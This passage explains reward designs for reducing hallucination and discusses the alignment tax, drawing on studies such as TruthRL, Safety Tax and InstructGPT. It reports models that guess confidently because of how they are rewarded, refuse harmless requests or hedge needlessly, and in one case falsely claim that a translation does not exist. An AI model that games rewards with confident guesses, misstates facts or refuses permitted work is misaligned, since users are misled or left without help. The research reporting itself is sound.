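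The models adjusted too little when the penalty for errors was high. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

A test score changes a model only if developers act on it, but in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the score is the reward and changes the model directly. Kang and colleagues' experiment with multiple-choice questions showed that a model learns to guess when abstaining is penalised as heavily as a wrong answer.

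Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect on unanswerable problems. They trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. To make unanswerable versions, they had OpenAI's o3-mini remove or alter essential information. Each question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

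In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, starting from 1, and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. Without the condition that the integers start from 1, the problem has several solutions. The integers could run from 27 to 44 with 37 erased, or from 18 to 52 with 21 erased. Given this version, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37.

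All four models abstained less often after ordinary training. On a set of unanswerable word problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models ended at 0% or 1%. Even before training, the models rarely abstained.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for abstaining on those. The table shows how often each model abstained after training without and with these problems, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

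| Model | Unanswerable word problems | Unanswerable factual questions | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

Shi and colleagues interpret the improvement on factual questions as a sign that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but the evidence doesn't establish this. All the factual questions were unanswerable, and the only answerable questions in the tests were mathematical, so a model that had started to decline factual questions in general would also score well.

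The reward also still encourages some guessing, because a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0 on a solvable problem. Abstaining earns more on average only if the problem is more likely to be unanswerable than the model is to solve it. A model with a 5% chance of solving a clearly solvable problem therefore does better on average by guessing. The training teaches a model to spot defective problems, which is a different skill from recognising that it lacks a fact.

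Shi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models. But gpt-5-thinking-mini, also a reasoning model, made about a third as many errors as o4-mini on SimpleQA, so learning to reason doesn't necessarily make a model hallucinate more. HalluHard's results for reasoning were also mixed.

### A reward that separates errors from abstentions

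During pre-training, developers could in principle penalise "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction. Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, told IBM Think that this might damage general performance, because researchers don't fully understand why the standard loss works so well. Changing the reward in later training is less risky.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared this with a two-level reward that gave −1 for both abstentions and wrong answers. Their training method, called GRPO, has the model write several answers to each question and computes

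advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times, with two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention. Under the three-level reward, the average is (2 − 5)/8, or −0.375. The abstention's reward of 0 is above average, so training makes abstaining more likely. If five answers are right and two are wrong, the average is 0.375 and abstaining becomes less likely. Training therefore favours abstaining when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which matches t = 0.5 in the threshold rule.

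Under the two-level reward, abstaining never has a higher advantage than a wrong answer. Its advantage is negative whenever any answer in the group is right, and when none is right, every advantage is zero, so abstention tends to disappear during training.

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In the last three columns, the prompt included retrieved documents.

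| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents | Abstains, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Two-level reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

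The two-level reward made the model more accurate and eliminated nearly all abstentions, but without documents the model was also wrong more often than before training. In that setting, the three-level reward led to accuracy 5.7 points lower than the two-level reward did, and an error rate 42.8 points lower. With documents, accuracy was 7.8 points lower and the error rate was 28.9 points lower.

Most of the abstentions were appropriate. On difficult CRAG questions that almost none of the methods could answer, the model trained with three levels abstained on 84.5% and answered the other 15.5% wrongly. The model trained with two levels was wrong on nearly all of them.

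Wei and colleagues also tried giving the full reward for abstaining on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. This didn't improve on the three-level reward. They suggest that the labels went out of date as the model learned, which is also a problem with refusal labels in SFT.

### A reward for accurate confidence

A model can also give an answer and say how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with the reward

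R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade probabilities. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer with the same confidence earns −0.81, but one with 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected reward works out to

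p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the model earns the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of being right, p. That reward is p², so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. With a 60% chance of being right, it can expect 0.36 if it states 60% but only 0.20 if it states 100%.

The reward for correctness is essential because, with the Brier term alone, the same honest answer would have an expected reward of −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues note that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, allowed this. The logarithmic score, another common way to grade forecasts, has the same weakness even when a correctness reward is added. At 60% confidence, the expected total is 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, which is again less than the 0 earned by a deliberate error.

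Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples so that the model would face different degrees of uncertainty. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets of factual, scientific, mathematical and common-sense questions, and measured calibration using expected calibration error (ECE).

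| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 53% | 53.3% | 40% |
| Ordinary 0-or-1 reward | 63.0% | 37% | 53.9% | 46% |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 3% | 56.2% | 21% |

The calibration reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. After mathematics training, calibration error on mathematics tests was 26% with the ordinary reward and 10% with the calibration reward, while accuracy was about 73% with both.

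In Damani and colleagues' results, ordinary reinforcement learning hurt calibration only on unfamiliar tasks, although they state the claim without this qualification. On HotpotQA, the ordinary reward reduced calibration error from 53% to 37%, because accuracy rose. The accuracy and calibration error of the model trained with this reward add up to 100%, which means that it stated almost complete confidence in every answer. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The calibration reward raised the AUROC to 0.69, where 1 would be perfect separation.

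The reward improved calibration more than the extra reasoning about uncertainty that came with it. When Damani and colleagues had the ordinary model reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 37% to 34%. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of only 9% even when they removed that reasoning.

On unfamiliar tasks, the calibration error remained at 21%. When the model gave different answers to the same question on separate attempts, its confidence in them sometimes added up to more than 100%, although only one could be right.

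The model trained with the calibration reward was well calibrated on HotpotQA but still answered 38% of the questions wrongly. Those answers do less harm if the user sees a low confidence beside them and takes it into account. A developer could also have the model abstain below a chosen confidence, but would lose some right answers.

### Abstaining too often

A model that declines too many questions isn't useful, as IBM's Kate Soule said in a podcast quoted by IBM Think. Some training methods cause this problem. Wei and colleagues trained models on factual questions, then tested them on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. The model trained with R-Tuning abstained on 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% before training. The model trained with the three-level reward abstained on only 2.7% and got 84.6% right. Rewarding abstention therefore doesn't in itself make a model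 abstain too often, though particular training methods can.

The amount of abstention training also matters. When Shi and colleagues made half of the training problems unanswerable, Llama's average accuracy on answerable mathematics problems fell from about 36% to 25%.

Whether a model abstains too often depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Wei and colleagues tried three rewards for abstaining and tested each model on CRAG with retrieved documents. The last two columns show each model's score per 100 questions, with a penalty of 1 or 3 points for each wrong answer.

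| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues judged that a reward of 0.5 caused excessive abstention, but they based this on a measure of truthfulness that uses a penalty of 1. At a penalty of 3, that reward gives the best result of the three. The three rewards correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, and each model did best, or close to it, when the test's penalty matched its threshold. The exception is the model with the 25% threshold, which at the matching penalty of a third would score 48.7, behind the 50% model's 50.1.

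### When users don't state the stakes

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics are limited because people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it must be to answer. A model could learn to follow stated thresholds perfectly and still guess too often in ordinary conversation. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences.

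The right threshold can also depend on details outside the question. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes from a lecture by Kalai, gives the example of a birthday, where a wrong date may be harmless in casual conversation but dangerous if a hospital uses it to check which treatment a patient should get. A fixed reward can't distinguish these cases unless the training examples include their context.

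Having the model state its confidence partly avoids the problem, because users can apply their own thresholds. This works only if users see the number and pay attention to it, and if the model remains calibrated on their kind of question. Damani and colleagues' results on unfamiliar tasks suggest that calibration is hard to maintain.

### How much benchmark scoring matters

Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy scores influence models because developers use them to choose training data, training methods, and which models to release. This is plausible, but the researchers don't measure how much hallucination it causes. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so companies don't always choose the model with the higher accuracy score.

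The evidence on training rewards is stronger. Wei and colleagues changed only the reward in their training method, and errors fell sharply. A developer can do this without waiting for benchmarks to change. Benchmarks have more influence on whether the developer wants to do it, since the resulting model may look worse on tests that count only right answers.

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards, including tests of science, mathematics, programming and following instructions. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a 10-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4, and a fair reply with factual errors should get 5 or 6, so a hallucination could still score higher than "I don't know".

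AA-Omniscience, a newer benchmark, subtracts points for wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues report in their lecture notes that Anthropic used a similar net score in a 2026 evaluation of its own. Neither changes how the established tests score abstentions. In April 2026, Kalai and colleagues were still calling for changes to the main benchmarks, which suggests that most had kept their old scoring.

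## What alignment training costs in general capability

A model's test score can fall after training even if the model hasn't lost an ability. For example, GPT-5-mini scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA only because it abstained more often. Such score drops make it harder to measure the alignment tax, the fall in general capability that alignment training causes.

Discussions of the alignment tax often mix four effects: lower scores on unrelated tasks, refusals of harmless requests, less varied answers and worse calibration. Only the lower scores are direct evidence of lost ability, and even those can have other causes. If a model could solve a kind of geometry problem before training and can't afterwards, however the problem is worded, it has lost an ability. A model that refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer process still has the explanation stored, and rewording the request may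 bring it out. A model that writes nearly the same story every time may still be able to write others, though it now gives them a very low probability. Poor calibration, as in GPT-4 after post-training, affects the confidence attached to answers more than the answers themselves.

### The first measurements

Before doing any alignment training, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested whether a prompt alone would reduce general capability, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They wrote a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, and tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters with and without it. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict a missing word in a passage, the prompt slightly lowered accuracy at every model size. Changing the question format affected accuracy much more. On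 two programming tests, small models did much worse with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better.

A prompt leaves the parameters unchanged, so forgetting can't explain any of these losses. Askell and colleagues suggest that the prompt confused the smaller models. They also trained the prompt's effect into the models, by minimising the KL divergence between a model given the prompt and one without it, and again found a small drop in performance on Lambada. They warned that more intensive alignment methods might cause larger drops.

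Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found larger losses when they turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT using SFT on human-written answers, followed by RLHF. The table shows scores out of 100 for the largest model (175 billion parameters) when the prompt included worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pre-training text |
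|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The SFT column comes from a separate, longer training run, so the columns don't show successive stages of one model. RLHF also raised some scores. Without worked examples, accuracy rose from 56% to 70% on a test of whether a passage supports a conclusion, and from 90% to 92% on judging the sentiment of short texts.

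The last column shows the remedy, which Ouyang and colleagues call PPO-ptx. (PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm they used.) It adds a third term to the usual RLHF objective:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model) + γ × average log-probability of pre-training text

To limit the loss of general capability, Ouyang and colleagues kept training the model to predict the next token in its original training text during reinforcement learning. They set γ, the weight on this pre-training objective, to 27.8 and used eight pre-training examples for every reinforcement learning episode, which doubled the training time. Raters liked the resulting answers about as much as those from reinforcement learning alone. With worked examples in the prompt, the added training removed the loss on SQuADv2 and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but translation and DROP scores didn't fully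 recover.

In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues tried a stronger KL penalty instead, raising β to 2, a hundred times its usual value. The reading scores still didn't recover, and the reward fell sharply. One likely reason the scores didn't recover is that the penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts, so it does little to protect behaviour on very different text.

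Some of the loss in reading scores may come from a change in style. SQuADv2 and DROP are scored by F1, which compares the words in the model's answer with those in a short target answer. One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the target is "25 to 44". If a model answers "The age group 25 to 44 had the second most people", three of its nine words match, ignoring "the", and all three target words are included. F1 is then 2 × (1/3 × 1) ÷ (1/3 + 1), or 0.5. The correct answer would lose half the credit because RLHF has taught the model to write full sentences.

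The DROP results fit this explanation. Without worked examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the RLHF model 13.1 and the PPO-ptx model 15.2, so PPO-ptx recovered little of the loss. With four examples of short answers in the prompt, the PPO-ptx model came within 2 points of GPT-3. A difference in answer style explains the translation results less convincingly, because RLHF still lowered the score by 13 points after the model had seen 15 examples of the right format.

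These losses came from training GPT-3 to follow instructions, not from making it safer. Raters put helpfulness first when they judged answers for training, and InstructGPT gave advice on stealing from a grocery store when asked. The training also helped users a lot, since raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

### What the remedy did to truthfulness

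InstructGPT also hallucinated less than GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising a supplied text. Ouyang and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it included information missing from the input, which is narrower than the usual definition. By this measure, the rate was 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT.

The results on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, show a cost of PPO-ptx. These are the shares of answers that an automated judge rated both true and informative:

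| Parameters | GPT-3 | RLHF | RLHF with pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 19% | 52% | 29% |
| 6 billion | 19% | 57% | 46% |
| 175 billion | 25% | 75% | 69% |

Mixing in pre-training text reduced the improvement at every model size, and removed most of it in the smallest model. This would be expected if web text contains the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests, since the added training term rewards the model for predicting such text. The updates that preserved reading and translation may therefore also have preserved some false beliefs common on the web.

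### Whether larger models lose less

The following month, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They trained models to be both helpful and harmless, then compared them with their base versions on seven tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and TriviaQA. Small models lost a lot of ability. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on prompts without worked examples and performed about the same on prompts with them. Bai and colleagues call such gains alignment bonuses and warn that studying only small models could give a false picture of large ones.

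RLHF seems to have made the larger models better at recognising a task without being shown how to do it, and probably didn't give them new knowledge. Its advantage disappeared when the prompt included several worked examples, which already show a base model what kind of answer the test requires. Bai and colleagues also found that RLHF improved the programming scores of models already trained on code, and they suggest this is because it made the models better at following instructions.

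The larger models improved on six of the seven tests but not on TriviaQA, the most direct test of factual recall among them. An overall average can therefore hide the capability loss that matters most for hallucination.

InstructGPT's results don't fit the claim that large enough models keep their general capability through alignment training. This table shows how many points GPT-3 models of three sizes lost after RLHF without pre-training text, when tested with worked examples in the prompt.

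| Test | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 17.8 |
| DROP | 3.8 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| French to English | 9.7 | 5.5 | 13.4 |
| HellaSwag | 2.0 | 0.6 | 3.2 |

The largest model lost the most on all four, even as a share of its starting score. Most of Anthropic's tests were multiple-choice, which makes answer style less important, but scores on HellaSwag, which both studies used, moved in opposite directions. OpenAI also used SFT on human-written answers before RLHF, while Anthropic skipped that stage. OpenAI's separate SFT model was already 5 points below GPT-3 on HellaSwag, so SFT may account for part of the difference. The training method seems to matter at least as much as model size.

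### Safety training in reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring how much safety training itself reduces general capability. It used SFT to train three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, all built from the same Qwen model, to refuse harmful questions. Each training run lasted five epochs and used 1,000 examples from one of two datasets.

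Huang and colleagues created one dataset, DirectRefusal, in which the reasoning before every refusal is the single sentence "I should not answer this question!" They sampled the other from SafeChain, whose examples contain long reasoning that varies with the question. In response to a request for classified details of FBI investigations, for example, the reasoning covers why the user might want them and what harm could follow, then ends in a refusal.

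To measure safety, the researchers asked each model 1,000 harmful questions it hadn't seen and had a moderation model judge the answers. To measure reasoning, they used AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500. These are the results for their main model, s1.1-32B, in per cent:

| Stage | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
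| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Training on DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered average reasoning accuracy by 31 points, more than reasoning training had added. The DirectRefusal training took about ten minutes on eight high-end chips. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed only about half of the harmful answers. The test favoured DirectRefusal because DirectRefusal's training examples came from the same family of data as the harmful test questions.

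For the other two models, Huang and colleagues measured reasoning with GPQA only.

| Stage | DeepSeek 32B, GPQA | DeepSeek 32B, harmful answers | LIMO 32B, GPQA | LIMO 32B, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55.6 | 50.7 | 49.5 | 29.5 |
| After SafeChain | 54.5 | 42.1 | 41.4 | 30.5 |
| After DirectRefusal | 40.4 | 6.3 | 34.8 | 1.2 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when developers train for one after the other. Reasoning scores consistently fell, but by very different amounts. DeepSeek 32B lost only 1 point on GPQA after SafeChain training, which is two questions if the test was the usual 198-question version. LIMO 32B lost 8 points after the same training and became no safer.

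The scores also don't show how the models failed. A model trained for five passes on 1,000 examples that all contain the same one-sentence thought may start to skip its reasoning on mathematics problems too, or even refuse them. Either would lower its score without reducing its mathematical skill. Reading the failed answers, or prompting the model to reason at length, would help distinguish these possibilities from a real loss of skill.

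SafeChain reported that training on its data could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues found the opposite. They suggest that the effect depends partly on how well the data matches the model. A DeepSeek reasoning model wrote SafeChain's examples, and DeepSeek 32B, which was trained on the outputs of a closely related model, lost the least reasoning ability.

### How much of the loss comes from safety

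*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax on reasoning as the drop in a model's reasoning performance from before safety training to after it, and attributes the whole drop to that training. Such a comparison shows what the training run cost. It can't show whether teaching a model to refuse caused the loss or whether any equally narrow training would have done the same. That requires a control model, trained for as long on harmless examples in the same format:

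cost of the safety content = score after harmless training − score after safety training

Suppose a model scores 60 before training, 50 after safety training and 53 after the harmless training. The ordinary comparison, between the scores before and after safety training, gives a safety tax of 10 points, but only 3 of those points come from the safety content.

Huang and colleagues had no such control, but their results contain some evidence that narrow training causes much of the damage. Reasoning training, which included no instruction to be harmful, raised s1.1-32B's rate of harmful answers from 17% to 60%. Safety training then weakened its reasoning. Both effects are what one would expect if each narrow stage erodes whatever it leaves out. Both safety datasets train the model to refuse, yet one reduced reasoning ability more than four times as much as the other. The datasets differ in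 their questions and in how often they lead the model to refuse, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of narrow training either.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found this loss and tested whether mismatched data causes it. The method rewrites an existing safety dataset so that its reasoning and answers are closer to what the target model would write itself. Compared with ordinary SFT, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for DirectRefusal and by 21.2% for another dataset, R1-ACT, while maintaining safety. The loss of reasoning also tended to be larger when the data differed more from the model's own output. Since rewording the examples recovered so much accuracy, refusing harmful requests probably doesn't cause most of the loss. However, the rewriting could also have changed what the examples taught,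 so this is weaker evidence than a matched control.

Alignment training can reduce general capability in ordinary chat models as well as reasoning models. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two such chat models on 10,000 safety examples, using SFT, DPO or both. In the table, a higher StrongREJECT score means better resistance to harmful requests. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a limit on length.

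| Model and training | StrongREJECT | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 56.6 | 1.9 | 71.1 | 67.3 |
| with SFT | 97.3 | 0.7 | 70.0 | 57.1 |
| with DPO | 97.7 | 0.3 | 66.2 | 41.2 |
| with SFT, then DPO | 99.9 | 0.3 | 69.0 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.8 | 3.3 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
| with SFT | 90.5 | 0.8 | 72.0 | 57.3 |
| with DPO | 63.6 | 1.6 | 73.4 | 63.2 |
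| with SFT, then DPO | 95.5 | 0.5 | 72.1 | 51.9 |

MMLU scores showed almost no decline in most of these runs. Instruction-following scores fell much more, with Llama losing 26 points after DPO. SimpleQA accuracy started very low and fell by half or more in every run. The models may have lost factual recall, or they may have abstained more often, since the scores count only correct answers. If they abstained more, hallucination could have gone down.

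Sun and colleagues also repeated the training on smaller Qwen models. Even within this one family, the effect of size depended on the training method. After SFT, IFEval scores fell by 5 points with 0.5 billion parameters, 3 points with 3 billion and 7 points with 7 billion. After DPO, the drop shrank steadily with size, from 6 points to 2 and then 1.

One of their comparisons comes close to testing harmless data. They added 10,000 general instruction examples to Qwen's safety SFT, expecting this to protect its abilities. Its SimpleQA score recovered to 3.5%, but MMLU fell to 69.9, IFEval to 53.4 and GPQA from 34.2 to 23.6, all lower than after safety training alone. Ordinary instruction data can therefore lower some scores at least as much as safety data does. Adding the instruction data also made the model less safe, lowering its StrongREJECT score from 90.5 to 70.4.

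Further safety training doesn't always weaken a model's reasoning. In *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026), a model became safer and scored higher on all four general reasoning tests when its training loss included a term that penalised unsafe reasoning and unsafe answers together. The versions with and without this term had both already gone through safety training, so the result doesn't show that safety training as a whole left reasoning intact. It is still evidence against the definition in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), which says that fine-tuning for safety will "inevitably" sacrifice general performance. The same survey cites a broader study of RLHF that found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering.

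All of these recent experiments start from models that developers had already post-trained, so they measure the loss of general capability from an extra round of safety training. The loss from the original safety training may be larger or smaller.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests, so researchers also need to count refusals of harmless ones. Benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench include harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Huang and colleagues didn't report such a test, so DirectRefusal's 0.8% rate of harmful answers doesn't show how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

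One of the questions treated as harmful asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. Before safety training, s1.1-32B reasoned at length and found the right word. After DirectRefusal, it declined to answer. After SafeChain, it falsely said that Spanish had no direct equivalent beginning with the same letter. The question is not clearly harmful, since a translator or a language student could have a good reason to ask it. For them, a refusal would make the model less useful. The SafeChain answer is worse than a refusal because the user gets a hallucination with no warning.

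Preference training can make a model refuse too often because raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness by different standards. Bai and colleagues collected separate preferences for each, and found that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at predicting the other. A refusal scores well for harmlessness but badly for helpfulness, so the mix of data affects how readily the final model refuses. Reward models trained on both kinds of data learned to favour helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. Larger reward models did better on both and were less sensitive to the mix.

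A model can also be too cautious without refusing. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's size, weight and density. The model almost certainly had enough information to say that the pumpkin would be destroyed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it answered this way partly because raters were told to reward humility about what the model knew.

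Instructions can have a similar effect. On TruthfulQA, Ouyang and colleagues instructed the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. The 6-billion-parameter RLHF model then gave true responses 93% of the time, but only 19% of its responses were both true and informative, compared with 57% without the instruction. The instruction didn't remove any knowledge from the model, so the drop shows how much useful information can be lost when a model becomes more cautious. This caution came from the prompt, but safety training can make the same kind of caution permanent.

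### Less varied answers

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) uses that term for response homogenisation, where a model's answers to the same prompt become more alike. It cites a 2024 study by Robert Kirk and colleagues of how RLHF affects generalisation and diversity. Preference training can cause homogenisation because it can make a model almost certain to choose an answer whose reward is only moderately higher, as in the earlier example of the marine biologist. Users will then hardly ever see the other answer, which may have been nearly as good.

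InstructGPT's training had a measurable effect of this kind on simple choices. Ouyang and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that he had completed the repair" and the same sentence with "she". They measured the entropy of each pair, which is 1 bit when both versions are equally likely and 0 when one version has all the probability.

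GPT-3's average entropy was 0.735 bits, equivalent to a 79–21 split between the two sentences. It was 0.618 after RLHF (85–15) and 0.503 after SFT (89–11), so preference training isn't the only stage that narrows a model's output. When pre-training text was mixed into RLHF, entropy was 0.737, almost the same as for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues used these pairs to study bias, and choosing between two given sentences is much simpler than writing varied text, so the figures are weak evidence of how alike a model's stories or essays would be.

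Someone asking for a person's birthday needs only the right date, but for brainstorming and other open-ended writing, a model that offers the same few ideas each time is less useful, even if a different prompt or a higher sampling temperature could produce others. Brainstorming made up 11% of the customer prompts that OpenAI used for its comparison data, and other open-ended writing made up 46%.

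Less variety can also make hallucinations harder to catch. Several of the methods described earlier treat disagreement between repeated answers as a sign of guessing. If training had made DeepSeek-V3 answer 3 July every time it was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, a consistency check would have accepted the wrong date.

### Whether the tax is now small

Bai and colleagues asked whether alignment training compromises the capabilities of large models and answered with "an almost-categorical no". Leading models have since become more capable while going through more alignment training, which seems to support that answer. But each new model also has more computation, better data and new training methods, so capability could rise overall even if alignment training lowered it. A model that scores 90 after alignment training might have scored 93 without it. Measuring that difference would require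 scores for the same model with and without alignment training, which developers rarely publish.

There are better reasons to expect a small alignment tax in commercial models. The largest recent losses come from crude training methods, such as five passes through 1,000 nearly identical refusals and no other data. Developers can combine safety training with other training. DeepSeek, for example, described the final reinforcement learning stage of its R1 model as improving helpfulness and harmlessness while refining reasoning. Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning and acknowledge that their findings may not apply to reinforcement learning.

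Developers also have a strong incentive to avoid visible losses. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a high alignment tax might keep a method from being adopted and would encourage people to use unaligned models. A company would probably reject a training recipe if its own tests showed serious damage to mathematics or programming. The incentive is weaker for abilities that developers test less often. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, MMLU scores barely changed in most runs while instruction-following dropped sharply, and in those by Bai and colleagues, factual recall was the exception to the general improvement. A small loss on the most popular benchmarks can therefore accompany a larger loss in recall of rare facts, in the variety of a model's answers, or in its willingness to answer harmless questions.

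## Why further training erases or hides earlier abilities, and what limits the loss

New training can damage old abilities because both depend on the same parameters. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and described it in small neural networks as early as 1989.

A model with two parameters, a and b, can show how further training erases an earlier ability. Suppose an old skill requires a to equal 1, so its loss is (a − 1)². A new skill requires a + b to equal 3, so its loss is (a + b − 3)². After the earlier training, a = 1.1 and b = −0.1, so the old skill's loss is 0.01 and the new skill's loss is 4.

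Gradient descent moves each parameter against the slope of the new loss, which here is −4 for both. With a learning rate of 0.1, both parameters rise by 0.4. The new loss falls to 1.44, but the old loss rises to 0.25. If training continues, it ends at a = 2.1 and b = 0.9, where the new loss is 0 and the old loss is 1.21.

The damage was avoidable, since a = 1 and b = 2 would have worked for both skills. But the new loss is zero everywhere on the line a + b = 3, so the new data doesn't favour that point over the others, and training stops at the point on the line nearest to where it started.

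For a small step with learning rate η, the effect on the old skill is approximately

change in old loss ≈ −η × ⟨g_old, g_new⟩

where g_old and g_new are the gradients of the two losses. If they point in similar directions, the new training helps the old skill. If they conflict, it does harm. In the example the inner product is −0.8, so the formula predicts a rise of 0.08. The real rise was 0.24, because the formula ignores the curvature of the loss.

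A language model has billions of parameters, but many facts share the same ones, so learning one fact can interfere with others. In the associative-memory account from Kaplan's group, for example, a new fact about an invented city disturbs stored facts about real cities with similar names.

### Erased abilities and hidden ones

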